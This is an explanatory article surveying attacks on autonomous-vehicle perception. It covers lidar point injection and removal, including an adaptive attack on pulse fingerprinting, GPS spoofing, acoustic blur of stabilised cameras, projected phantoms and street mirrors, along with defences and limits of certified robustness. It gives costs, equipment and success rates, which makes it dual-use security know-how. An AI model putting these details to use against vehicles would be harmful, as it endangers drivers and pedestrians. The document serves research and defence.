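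A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the time signals take to travel from each satellite to the receiver, so an error of 100 nanoseconds changes the measured distance to a satellite by 30 metres. Xu and colleagues describe how an attacker transmits strong imitation signals until the receiver locks onto them, then alters their apparent travel times or the data they contain. To change the calculated position, the attacker needs a set of delays that all fit one false location, because delaying every signal equally would only make the receiver's clock wrong. Xu and colleagues cite a demonstration against self-driving vehicles that used a pen-sized device costing $223.

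### How much of the lidar's view an attacker can change

Early attacks on lidar could produce only fragments of an object. A 2017 attack injected about 10 false points. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reported false points across 8 degrees of the horizontal view, but injecting them without regard to the detector did not fool Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reported that at most 200 points could be injected stably.

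A real car just ahead fills about 15 degrees of the lidar's view and returns about 2,000 points. These attacks produced only 200 points across 8 degrees, so they relied on detector errors, such as classifying far too few points as a nearby car.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues showed that an attacker may not need the detector to make a mistake. They aimed an improved laser system at a stationary VLP-16, an older spinning lidar that nearly all earlier studies had used, from 2 to 10 metres away. Indoors and outdoors, they injected between 6,131 and 7,950 points across more than 80 degrees, and could arrange them in the shape of a car, a person or a piece of text. Points were typically about 10 centimetres out of position within a frame, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 centimetres between frames. The phantom car could therefore be coherent in a single frame but might not be over several,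 because a shift of 35 centimetres in a tenth of a second corresponds to a speed of 3.5 metres a second, while a parked car stays still.

Other researchers have used injected points to mislead a vehicle about its own location, as in *SLAMSpoof* (2025) and a later version, *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026).

An attacker can also hide a real object by moving its points somewhere else. Most lidars ignore anything closer than a minimum distance, so one method creates echoes that seem to come from within that distance. This method requires the attacker to synchronize with the lidar. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues developed a cruder method, high-frequency removal, that doesn't need synchronization. The attacker fires pulses faster than the lidar does, so nearly every measurement in the affected area picks up a false echo at a random distance. On the VLP-16 this removed 5,358 points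 across about 86 degrees. In a test with five real cars in front of the lidar, Apollo's detector missed all of them for more than 10 seconds.

High-frequency removal replaces the cars with scattered points that no ordinary street would produce. The false scene is therefore incoherent, and the attack is closer to jamming, as Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) say in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. They expect software to be able to recognise the random pattern. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the false points as statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the point cloud. This seems to contradict the first paper, but the two claims concern different tasks. Software might recognise that part of the view has turned to noise and still be unable to recover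 the pedestrian who was standing there. The detector reports no pedestrian, and a vehicle that doesn't check for noise may drive on.

### What newer lidars prevent

Many newer lidars randomise the time between shots, and some also give their pulses a recognisable pattern, called a fingerprint. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop nearby lidars from interfering with each other, but the features also make spoofing harder. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues measured injection on seven lidars and could inject a pattern of their choice only on the VLP-16. Another older model fires two beams at once, so its false points always came in pairs at the same distance. The other five had random timing or fingerprints.

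With random timing, the attacker can't predict when the lidar will fire next, so false points appear at the wrong distance. Across the lidars the researchers measured, the typical error ranged from 1.5 to 110 metres. Sato and colleagues simulated injecting a phantom car at distances of up to 14 metres and tested five detectors, all trained on the same recorded drives. The detectors reported an object at the chosen place in 80% to 100% of cases without random timing, but their average rates fell to between 16% and 34% with it.

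The training data made a large difference. One of the five designs, retrained on another dataset, nuScenes, still reported an object every time, even when the errors reached 191 metres. It could also detect a car from as few as 10 points. Points scattered over such distances no longer form a car, so these false detections seem to come largely from the network itself. However, detectors that were easy to fool with phantoms were generally harder to fool by removing points, because they could find the real car from the few points that remained.

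Fingerprinting protected much better against removal than against injection. The Hesai XT32 lidar appears to fingerprint each measurement by sending two pulses and accepting an echo only if the gap between them matches. Random pulses sometimes match by chance, which let the attacker change about 113 points. In simulation, 100 well-placed points were usually enough to create a phantom, so fingerprinting reduced the success of injection by only 3% on average. Removal was harder because a car that loses 100 points usually has many left.

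Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues also simulated a vehicle running Apollo as it drove towards a stationary car at 40 kilometres an hour. When high-frequency removal began at 18 metres or farther, the vehicle crashed in all ten trials with each of three lidars that lacked fingerprinting. It never crashed with the XT32.

Two years after the first version of those results appeared, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented an adaptive attack on fingerprinting. They estimate the chance that an attack pulse passes the fingerprint check as min(1, Tα/T_A), where T_A is the time between attack pulses and Tα is the timing error that the lidar tolerates. Pulses therefore pass more often when they are closer together, and always pass when they are less than Tα apart. A laser can't sustain this rate at full power, so the attack concentrates its pulses on the moments when the lidar is scanning the object to be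 hidden. In stationary tests, the attack removed 96% of the points within an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high on the XT32, and all of them on the AT128, another fingerprinted lidar.

### Attacks on moving cars

*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* describes spoofing as hard to sustain against a moving vehicle because the attacker has to keep aiming precisely. Previous tests had reached only about 5 kilometres an hour or had kept the attacker and victim at similar speeds. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes a laser attack of the second kind.

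Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a system that tracks a lidar and turns the attack laser to follow it. The parts cost about $2,300, not counting laboratory equipment and a laptop. The researchers placed the system beside a straight, flat private road, with a pedestrian standing nearby, both 2 metres from the lane. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards them at up to 60 kilometres an hour, and the attack started when the car was about 110 metres away. The researchers measured the results over the last 70 metres.

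The researchers used high-frequency removal on the Livox Horizon, which has random timing, and the adaptive version on the fingerprinted AT128. The table compares the attacks' success rates at 60 kilometres an hour with how often each detector missed the pedestrian without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attacked | Horizon, missed without attack | AT128, attacked | AT128, missed without attack |
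|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

The Horizon results are strong. The researchers estimate that a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour needs 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time, and the attack hid the pedestrian almost continuously until the car was that close. The AT128 results are convincing only at longer distances. If the success rate counts every missed frame, the detector missed the pedestrian at 20 to 30 metres about as often without the attack as with it. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attribute the drop in success at close range to their receiver, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's pulses, but the weak detector makes it difficult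 to tell how well the attack worked there.

They also injected a phantom wall into the readings of an older lidar with a predictable scan, on a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour. The wall contained about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 metres away and about 400 in the last 10 metres.

A person drove the car in all of these tests, so the false readings could not affect its motion. The closed-loop tests, in which the driving system acted on the readings, were much slower. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues used a small vehicle with the same older lidar, controlled by the open-source driving system Autoware.ai. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car. Under high-frequency removal, it drove into the inflatable car at up to 5 kilometres an hour. In a separate test at up to 15 kilometres an hour, it stopped for a phantom wall and stayed stopped for as long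 as the attack continued.

In these tests, Autoware.ai's detector grouped nearby points into objects with a fixed clustering procedure rather than a neural network, and false readings were enough to mislead it. The tests don't show that the same attacks would work on a commercial robotaxi, because the researchers could not test the lidars that companies such as Waymo build for themselves, and those vehicles may have their own countermeasures.

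### What each attacker has to know

A spoofer mainly needs to know about the sensor, while someone designing an adversarial sticker mainly needs to know about the network.

| Attack | Knowledge of the sensor | Knowledge of the network | Effort during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injecting a chosen shape into lidar | Exact scan pattern and current position in the scan | None, if enough points are available | Constant aim and precise timing |
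| High-frequency removal | Laser wavelength | None | Constant aim |
| Adaptive removal against fingerprints | Wavelength and approximate scan timing | None | Constant aim and reception of the lidar's pulses |
| GPS spoofing | Signal format | None | A stronger signal than the satellites' |
| Adversarial sticker or object | How the object will appear to the sensor | The model, or a substitute for it | None once it is in place |

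Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues call synchronized spoofing "white-box" and high-frequency removal "black-box" with respect to the lidar. Neither attack requires access to the vehicle's network. What an attacker learns from one lidar applies to other vehicles with the same lidar model, even if their software differs.

Attacks designed on a substitute network are less dependable. Most of the sign attacks that Wang and colleagues computed on public detectors failed on commercial cars. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* similarly lists dependence on a particular model architecture as a limitation of adversarial objects designed to fool lidar. A carmaker might therefore disable a sticker by retraining its network, but this might not affect a spoofer. Changing the lidar could disable the spoofer and leave the sticker working.

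The sticker has a practical advantage because it can stay on the sign for weeks after the attacker has left. A spoofer has to be within range and keep transmitting, which limits how many vehicles one device can attack and makes it more likely to be found.

Spoofers can still benefit from knowing the network. An attacker who can place only 100 points would want to know whether the victim's detector will detect so few points as a car. If it won't, the attacker can look for an arrangement of points that exploits a weakness in the detector, but that requires knowing both the lidar and the network.

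## Attacks that fall between the two definitions

A phantom car made of thousands of false lidar points is clearly sensor spoofing, and a stop sign with stickers computed to mislead the network is clearly a physical adversarial example. Many published attacks are harder to classify. Some send false light signals into a sensor but also depend on a mistake by the network. Others don't interfere with the sensor, but show the camera a picture of a pedestrian, which the network recognises as a pedestrian.

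Two tests help sort these cases. The transfer test checks whether an attack also works on a different model. If one detector reports a car from a set of false lidar points and another reports nothing from the same points, the weakness is probably in the first detector. The coherence test checks whether the readings could have come from a physically possible scene other than the true one.

The coherence test needs refining because many scenes can produce the same readings. An image of a street could also come from a large photograph of that street. The refined test is whether the network's answer would be correct in one of those other scenes. In symbols, an attack that produces the readings x meets the test if there is a possible world v, different from the true world w, such that S(v) = x and f(x) is correct in v. For the phantom car with thousands of points, v is a street with a real car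 in it. The stop sign with stickers doesn't meet the test, because "speed limit" would be wrong in any scene that could produce that image.

### Where the tests can mislead

Adversarial examples often transfer between models trained on similar data, so an attack that works on several models isn't necessarily a spoof. The transfer test is therefore more informative when an attack fails it. An attack that works on one detector and fails on others probably exploits something particular to that detector. If it works on all of them, it may be exploiting a weakness they share or presenting a convincing false scene.

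The definition of an adversarial example is also hard to apply to lidar, because the input has to cause a mistake that a competent observer wouldn't make, and nobody drives by reading a point cloud. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* points out that this also changes what limits the attacker. A change to an image has to be small enough that people don't notice it, while false lidar points only have to be ones that the attacker's equipment can produce.

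Physical rules can be used instead of the observer's judgment. The geometry of a lidar determines roughly how many points a car 6 metres away should return and which laser beams it should block. If a program that receives only the same points as the detector can use these rules to reject a phantom car, the detector had enough information to reject it too.

### Lidar points optimised against one detector

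In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, researchers could inject about 100 false points, about 60 of them stable. When they placed the points without regard to the detector, the attack failed against Apollo, even though they tried 100 angles around the car and 100 random shapes 4 to 6 metres away.

They then used full knowledge of the software to choose where the points should go. Apollo divides the area around the car into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and gives its network eight numbers for each cell, such as the number of points and the greatest height. The network estimates how likely each cell is to belong to an obstacle. Let x be the true scan, T a pattern of false points, and A the set of patterns the laser equipment can produce. The attacker looks for

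min over T in A of L(x ⊕ T),

where ⊕ merges the false points with the true scan and L is small when the network is confident that there is an obstacle at the chosen place. The constraint is A, which plays the part that ε plays for images. The researchers started from patterns they had recorded with a real laser and allowed the search only to rotate them, shift them and change their height.

An ordinary gradient search often got stuck, so the attack started the search from many different positions. Averaged over attacks with 20, 40 and 60 points, this raised the success rate from 18.9% to 43.3%. With 60 points, the success rate was about 75%. The same 60 points still produced a phantom more than 75% of the time, on average, over the next 15 frames, or about 1.5 seconds.

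These results come from digitally adding points to 300 scans from a 30-second recorded drive, and the laser tests took place indoors. In Apollo's simulator, a phantom obstacle made a vehicle brake from 43 kilometres an hour to a stop within a second, and another kept a vehicle waiting after the traffic light turned green. The simulator had no physics engine and moved the vehicle exactly as Apollo planned, so the tests showed how the phantoms affected Apollo's decisions but not how a real car would have moved.

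The researchers also partly explained Apollo's mistake. In one case they injected 20 points, and Apollo detected an obstacle made up of 283 points. The rest were genuine reflections from the road, which Apollo had grouped with the false points because its grid discards much of the height information.

The attack also did badly on the transfer test. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception* describes 20 patterns, optimised in the same way, that fooled a later version of Apollo. None of them fooled PointPillars or PointRCNN, two detectors that organise the points differently. This was a small test, with only 20 patterns and two detectors.

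The attack doesn't meet the coherence test either, since a real car just ahead would return far more than 60 points. The attacker needs a counterfeit signal to get the points into the scan and a weakness in the detector to make it mistake them for a car. This is an adversarial sensor attack, in which the attacker chooses the pattern of a counterfeit signal to exploit a weakness in the learned model that reads it.

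### Why 60 points can pass for a car

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* investigated how so few points could be enough. A real car returns few points when something in front hides most of it or when it is far away. The researchers suspected that detectors learn to recognise these sparse patterns without learning the circumstances that make them possible.

To test this, they took the points of 100 partly hidden cars from recorded scans and moved them to 5 to 8 metres in front of the lidar, with nothing in the way. A car there should have returned far more points. Apollo, PointPillars and PointRCNN detected all 100, and for 99.5% of the cars the detector's confidence changed by less than 10%. The researchers repeated the experiment with 100 cars that had been more than 30 metres away, and the detectors again detected all of them.

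They attribute this to detectors learning to infer a whole car from its visible part. The networks respond mainly to points that are close together, and a partly hidden car may be several metres behind the object blocking it, so a network can learn to recognise the car without connecting it to that object. Designers also want a detector to recognise a car wherever it is, which makes the network less sensitive to whether the car has the right number of points for its distance.

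An attacker can exploit this without knowing anything about the victim's network, by copying the points of a partly hidden car from a recording or generating them from a three-dimensional model. The researchers tested such patterns on about 15,000 recorded scans. With more than 60 points, the attack succeeded over 80% of the time on all three detectors, and one pattern of only 38 points also fooled all three. Most of these tests were again digital, but the researchers produced two of the patterns with a laser in the laboratory. When they inserted recordings of those two patterns into the scans, the success rate was between 75% and 98%, depending on the detector.

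The attack still works when the model changes, so the transfer test alone would suggest a convincing false scene. But it fails the coherence test, because an unobstructed car at that distance would return more points. It transfers because the three detectors share a weakness. The researchers also tested versions of PointPillars and PointRCNN saved during training and found that the attack worked better as the detectors became more accurate, which suggests that normal training produces the weakness.

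The repairs also support this diagnosis. The researchers first added false cars to the training data of PointPillars and PointRCNN. This reduced the attack's success rate from 83.6% to 70.1% on one detector and from 88.3% to 79.7% on the other, but both became more than 10% worse at detecting the most heavily hidden real cars. The detectors seemed to become more likely to reject any sparse car, real or false, without learning when a car should be sparse.

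Their next repair, CARLO, checks each detected car against the physics of lidar. Every laser beam that reaches a surface must have passed through empty space on the way, so the program can calculate how much of the box around a supposed car is empty:

empty share = cells in the box that a beam passed through ÷ all cells in the box.

A real car blocks the beams at its near side, which keeps this share low. A phantom of 60 points lets most beams through, so the share is high. In the researchers' data, the values for real and false cars didn't overlap. However, the calculation took about 100 milliseconds per car, so CARLO begins with a quicker check:

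penetration share = points behind the box ÷ all points in the direction of the box.

The slower calculation runs only on cases the quick check can't settle, which reduces the average time to 8.5 milliseconds per car.

The other repair, sequential view fusion (SVF), changes the network. It first arranges the points as they appear from the lidar's position, where a hidden car and the object in front of it are next to each other. One network estimates how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle, and the usual detector then receives the points and these estimates. The order matters because earlier designs that gave a network both views at once were as easy to fool as the original. The network in those designs relied mostly on the three-dimensional view.

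| Defence | Average success of the attack | Success at the 200-point limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 80% | More than 95% |
| CARLO | About 5.5% | Less than 9.5% |
| Sequential view fusion | About 2.3% | Less than 4.5% |

Neither CARLO nor SVF uses another sensor or any information about where the light came from. The false points contained enough evidence to reject the phantom, but the original detectors did not use it. CARLO also reduced the success rate of the patterns optimised against Apollo from more than 95% to less than 5%. Only about 0.5% of the detections that CARLO rejected were real cars, all of them at least 40 metres away. SVF made the detectors slightly less accurate.

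The adaptive tests were less demanding than these figures might suggest. Against CARLO, the simulated attacker tried to shrink the box around the phantom to reduce the share of it that was empty, but could only move and rotate a fixed pattern, which hardly changes the box's size. The researchers acknowledge that better adaptive attacks might succeed.

They also expect both defences to fail if an attacker can place about 1,500 points where a real car would produce them. They argue that no model could then tell the phantom from a real car by the points alone, and that the safest response would be to brake. Sato and colleagues have since exceeded that number on the same model of lidar. The same phantom car can therefore change from an adversarial sensor attack into a coherent spoof as the attacker's equipment improves.

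### Sound that blurs a camera image

Many cameras have a stabiliser, which uses inertial sensors to measure how the camera shakes and then moves the lens or adjusts the image to compensate. *Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows that an attacker can use sound to make these sensors report false motion. The stabiliser then compensates for the false motion and blurs the image, even though the attacker has sent the camera no light.

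The attacker can change the direction and amount of blur but can't choose individual pixels. False sideways or upward acceleration smears the image in a straight line, false forward acceleration smears it towards or away from the centre, and false rotation smears it in arcs. Larger false motions and longer camera exposures increase the blur. In their computer model, Ji and colleagues describe the whole attack with four numbers, three for acceleration and one for the rate of rotation.

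In this threat model, the attacker has studied a camera of the same model and can see the detector's detections and confidence scores, but knows nothing else about the network. A search program tries different values for the four numbers that determine the blur, using the detector's output to choose which values to try next. It looks for a blur that hides a real object, creates a false one, or changes how the detector labels a real one.

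In simulation, Ji and colleagues applied the method to 400 road images and five detectors, including the camera detector from Apollo. It hid objects in 100% of attempts, created some kind of road user, traffic light or stop sign in 87.9%, and changed labels in a way that would matter for driving in 95.1%. Average success rates for creating one particular kind of object were much lower, between 16.6% and 46.2%. The researchers also used real sound against a Samsung S20 phone in a moving vehicle, where the success rates were 98.3% for hiding an object, 43.7% for creating one and 43.1% for changing a label. They ran the detectors on the phone's images, so these figures don't show how a vehicle would have reacted.

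This attack shows why the coherence test has to take the network's answer into account. A camera that really shook, with no working stabiliser, could have taken the same blurred picture, so another physical situation fits the readings. But when the detector reports a person in a blurred image of an empty road, the answer is wrong in that situation too, because the road would still be empty. Ji and colleagues describe such images as meaningless to a human. Creating objects in this way is therefore an adversarial sensor attack, and so is changing an object's label when a person could still recognise the object.

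When an attack hides a car by blurring the image heavily, the car may be impossible for anyone to find. In that case, the attack has destroyed information and is closer to jamming. The 100% success rate probably includes both these failures and ones where the detector missed a car that was still recognizable.

The search chose the blur separately for each of the five detectors, so the high success rates on all of them are not evidence of transfer. A fair test would choose a blur for one detector and apply it unchanged to the others. Light blurs that depend on one detector's peculiarities might fail, but a blur that removes a car's outline would probably hide the car from any detector.

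An attacker can achieve the same purpose more directly with light. *GhostImage* (2020) describes an attack that projects optimised patterns into a camera through lens flare, the bright spots that appear when strong light reflects inside a lens. The attack succeeded up to 100% of the time, depending on the distance between projector and camera. Here again, the attacker sends a false signal designed for the network that will interpret it.

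### Pictures of pedestrians and signs

*Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that use ordinary pictures instead of computed patterns to fool advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS). A "phantom" is the paper's term for a flat picture that such a system treats as a real object. When the researchers projected an image of a pedestrian onto the road, the Autopilot of a Tesla Model X braked. A projected road sign caused false notifications from the Mobileye 630, a camera unit that warns drivers of hazards.

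A phantom can also be very brief. The researchers hid a stop sign in an advertisement on a digital billboard, and Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road after the sign appeared for 125 milliseconds. In *Demo*, a short 2021 paper, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues describe a version with a 42-inch television beside their test car's route on a university campus. They added a stop sign to half a second of a McDonald's advertisement, and the car again stopped.

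The attack worked on two commercial products without anyone computing a pattern for a particular network. Nassi and colleagues say that it requires no special expertise or knowledge of the model. It should therefore work on a different model too, provided that the new model also identifies objects by their appearance.

The detector's answer also matches what the picture shows. A camera pointed at a projected pedestrian records real light from the road, and that light forms the image of a pedestrian. With an adversarial sticker, the network reports something that the picture doesn't show. A life-size photograph of a pedestrian on a board is printed, like the sticker, but it would be a phantom because the printed image resembles the network's answer.

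Even so, the detector misreads the street where a human driver might not. Someone who saw the whole billboard would understand that a stop sign in a hamburger advertisement isn't an instruction to stop. A phantom that a competent observer would recognise as fake also meets the broad definition of a physical adversarial example. Nassi and colleagues attribute the weakness to training, which never taught the models to tell real objects from fake ones. Their countermeasure, GhostBusters, combines four small networks that examine the object's light, surface, context and depth using only the camera. It recognised 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real objects.

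Phantoms therefore meet the coherence test only approximately. A street with a real pedestrian would produce a similar image, but small differences in lighting and texture can reveal the fake. Depth sensors make the difference much clearer, since a picture on the road has no height. Nassi and colleagues infer that the Tesla relied more on its camera than on its depth sensors. They had earlier suggested that it followed a "better safe than sorry" policy, a plausible guess about software they couldn't inspect.

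### Real echoes from a misleading direction

A mirror attack on lidar doesn't fit neatly into either definition. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, placed flat mirrors in the street and sent no signal of their own. When one of the lidar's pulses hits a mirror, it bounces towards another surface, reflects there and returns by the same route. The lidar measures the travel time correctly but assumes that the pulse travelled in a straight line. It therefore places a point behind the mirror, at the distance

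d = distance from lidar to mirror + distance from mirror to the reflected surface.

If the mirror is 6 metres away and a wall is 4 metres from the mirror, the lidar registers a surface 10 metres away in the direction of the mirror, where there may be nothing.

A mirror can also hide an object. Yahia and colleagues put a traffic cone 4 metres in front of a parked test car, with a 60 by 40 centimetre mirror between the two. The cone disappeared from the lidar's readings at all four tilt angles they tested. The driving software, Autoware, marked the area as free road because the reflected pulses looked like returns from the ground.

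To add an object, the researchers arranged square mirror tiles beside an intersection so that they reflected a roadside structure. The mirrors for the experiments cost about $60. With two tiles, Autoware's detector reported an unknown object. With four, it reported a car with 65% confidence, and with six, a car with 74% confidence. The researchers then let Autoware drive a test vehicle at 8 kilometres an hour towards the six tiles, and the vehicle stopped whenever the phantom car appeared. The angle of the mirrors determined when that happened. At 30 degrees the phantom appeared suddenly at close range and the vehicle braked hard, while at 60 degrees it appeared before the turn and the vehicle stopped early.

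Yahia and colleagues call the attack "spoofing" in their title but also describe it as a form of physical-world adversarial example. As in spoofing, the readings show surfaces where there are none, but the attacker doesn't send the counterfeit signal that spoofing requires. As in a physical adversarial example, the attacker only puts an object in the street and the lidar works as designed, but the point cloud isn't the true record of the street that this definition requires. The error arises before the network receives any data, when the lidar calculates positions from an incorrect path for the light.

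The mirror attack meets the coherence test because a real surface behind the mirror's position would produce much the same points. It also requires no knowledge of the network, so it should still work if the model changes, although the vehicle tests used only one main detector. That detector also mislabelled the reflection of a roadside structure as a car. The error mattered little here because a piece of wall in the road is also a reason to stop, so Autoware's decision would have been correct if the reflected surface had really been there.

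### Classifying attacks by entry point and weakness

The point where the attacker intervenes and the weakness the attack exploits can vary independently, so the table shows the point of intervention by row and the weakness by column. Phantom pictures are in the middle column because they resemble what the detector reports, even if a closer look at the image would show that they are flat. Acoustic blur appears twice because slight blur can cause a misreading, while heavy blur can remove the object from the image.

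| Point of intervention | The network misreads the evidence | The readings fit a false scene | The readings have lost the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object or light in the street | Computed stickers on a stop sign | Projected, displayed or printed phantoms, for a camera alone; mirrors that add or hide objects in lidar | |
| The signal reaching a sensor | Lidar points optimised against Apollo; sparse lidar points copied from hidden or distant cars; acoustic blur that creates or relabels objects; optimised light patterns in lens flare | Thousands of lidar points in the shape of a car; false satellite signals that agree on one position | High-frequency removal of lidar points; acoustic blur heavy enough to erase an object |

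## Why a robust network still believes a coherent spoof

If false lidar points match those of a real car, no detector can tell the two apart from the points alone, and the same reasoning applies to any sensor and any network. Let w be a street with an empty lane, and w′ the same street with a pedestrian in the lane. The argument has three premises:

1. A coherent spoof in w produces the readings x′ = S(w′), which are what the sensors would report if the pedestrian were there.
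2. A safe vehicle has to brake when the pedestrian really is there.
3. The network knows nothing about the street except the readings.

Because the network computes its action as a = f(x), it takes the same action f(x′) in both streets. If it brakes, the vehicle stops for nothing in w, and if it continues, the vehicle hits the pedestrian in w′, so no function f avoids both errors. Choosing at random doesn't avoid them either, since a network that braked for x′ 90% of the time would hit one real pedestrian in ten and still stop for nine phantoms in ten.

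A better network could recognise a stop sign with stickers on it, because the image still contains enough information to identify the sign, but a coherent spoof leaves nothing in the readings that such a network could use to get the right answer.

The same argument applies when a pedestrian is in the lane and the attacker makes the sensors show an empty street. The mirrors that hid a traffic cone from a lidar came close to this. Hiding an object is arguably worse than faking one, because a vehicle can stop when an obstacle might be fake, but it could never move if it also stopped whenever an empty road might be fake.

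### The distance between an empty street and a pedestrian

Certified robustness might seem to offer a way out, since the guarantee covers every change within its radius, whatever caused the change. But a phantom pedestrian is a very large change. Suppose it fills 50 by 100 pixels of a camera image and changes each pixel's three colour values by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. That makes 15,000 changed values, and the ℓ2 size of the change is

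√15,000 × 0.3 ≈ 37.

The certified radius in the earlier example of randomized smoothing was 1.16. The phantom is about 32 times that far away, so the certificate doesn't cover it. Even radii of 2 or 3 are hard to certify. In ImageNet tests by Cohen and colleagues, the share of photographs with a certified correct answer fell from 37% at a radius of 1 to 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) combined smoothing with adversarial training and raised the share at a radius of 0.5 from 49% to 56%, but its ImageNet results stop at a radius of 3.5.

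Adding more noise can't realistically close the gap. Cohen and colleagues calculate that certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 noisy copies of the image, even if the network gives the same answer on all of them. At that ratio, a radius of 37 requires a σ of about 9, which is nine times the full range from black to white. They also point out that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise, but the distance between the two images grows as well. Doubling the resolution in both directions roughly doubles the tolerable noise, because averaging four pixels halves the noise, but it also doubles the distance, because the pedestrian fills four times as many pixels.

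Even if researchers overcame all this and built a useful network with a radius of 37, the two images would be the same distance apart whether the pedestrian was a phantom or a person. If the network always answered "empty road" for images within 37 of the empty street, it would therefore give the same answer when someone really stepped into the lane.

The network can classify both images correctly only if the radii are much smaller. The set of images it classifies as an empty road can't overlap the set it classifies as a pedestrian, since an image in both would need two different labels. The two radii can therefore add up to no more than about 37, or about 18 each if they are equal.

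The limit is much tighter for a pedestrian who is small or hard to see. Someone in dark clothes far down the road might fill 4 by 10 pixels and differ from the road by only 0.1 in each of their 120 colour values, which gives a distance of √120 × 0.1 ≈ 1.1. This is less than 1.16, so a certificate for "empty road" with that radius would guarantee that the network misses this person.

### Networks that ignore real changes

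A classifier that gave the same answer for every image would be perfectly robust, because no change to the image could alter its answer, but it would be useless. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show that resistance to small changes is not enough. A network is excessively invariant when its output stays the same even though a change to the input has changed the correct answer.

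Ordinary networks can have this problem too. An earlier paper, *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018), used a network that can run backwards, from its internal numbers to an image. Only some of those numbers determine the class. The researchers took these from one image and the rest from a second, then ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first image for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They also used a gradient search to produce such images for a standard network, whose outputs matched closely but not exactly. However, these images could be very different from the originals, so the experiment doesn't show what happens within a certified radius.

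*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines ε\*(x) as the size of the smallest change that gives an image x a different correct class. If a network's answer stays constant over a radius larger than ε\*(x), the network must misclassify that nearest image of another class. If the radius is smaller, the network may still be fooled by changes beyond it that leave the correct class the same.

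No single radius avoids both problems, because the norm doesn't match human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet photograph with a change of ℓ2 size 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry in another with a change of size 22. Random noise of the same size left the photographs looking almost unchanged. Tramèr's group expects the same problem in any image collection that contains small objects, which would include most pictures of a street.

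A measure of distance that always agreed with human judgement would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a measure, anyone could classify a new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

Researchers tested the trade-off on handwritten digits, the only common image task that then had networks able to resist large changes. A program altered 100 digits to look like other digits, changing no pixel by more than 0.4, and one of the researchers altered others by hand within the same limit. Forty people labelled the results. At least 70% of them agreed on the same new digit for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

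The researchers showed these images to a network with a certified accuracy of 87% against changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's images, the network gave the original digit 96% of the time but matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade images, it matched them only 12% of the time. The certificate was mathematically correct, but the network kept its original answer after the digit had changed.

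Robust training made this problem worse. People gave some images new labels after changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. An undefended network agreed with those new labels 33% of the time, while an adversarially trained network never did. Networks trained to resist larger changes generally agreed with people less often, and even those trained against changes below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

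These results come from simple images and small samples. Only 21 of the program's 100 images changed class for human viewers at the 0.3 limit. The examples with photographs show that the norm is a poor guide to meaning, but they don't show that robust training makes current driving networks ignore pedestrians. The limit in the distance calculation doesn't depend on these experiments, though, and applies to any network that has to give different answers for the two streets.

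A network that agreed with people about every image would still be fooled by a coherent spoof. Like the altered digits, a phantom pedestrian changes what a viewer sees, so "pedestrian" is the correct description of the image even though the street is empty. A network without excessive sensitivity or excessive invariance would interpret x′ correctly and therefore brake.

### The odds that an obstacle is real

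Although the readings can't reveal which street the vehicle is in, one street may be much more likely than the other. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an obstacle is real after the vehicle has received x′:

P(real | x′) / P(spoof | x′) = [P(real) / P(spoof)] × [P(x′ | real) / P(x′ | spoof)].

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, the odds before the readings arrive. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the readings are under each explanation. For a perfect imitation the likelihood ratio is 1, so the readings don't change the odds.

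Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real obstacle at a given moment is 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a spoofed one is 1 in 10 million. When sensor readings show an obstacle, the odds are then 1,000 to 1 that it is real, and braking is clearly right. A vehicle that ignored such readings would hit 1,000 real obstacles for every unnecessary stop it avoided.

Braking can be right even when a spoof is more likely than a real pedestrian. Suppose an attacker keeps returning to one crossing, and the chance of a spoof there rises to 1 in 1,000. The odds are now 10 to 1 in favour of a spoof, which leaves a 9% chance that the pedestrian is real. That risk is far too high to accept just to avoid an unnecessary stop.

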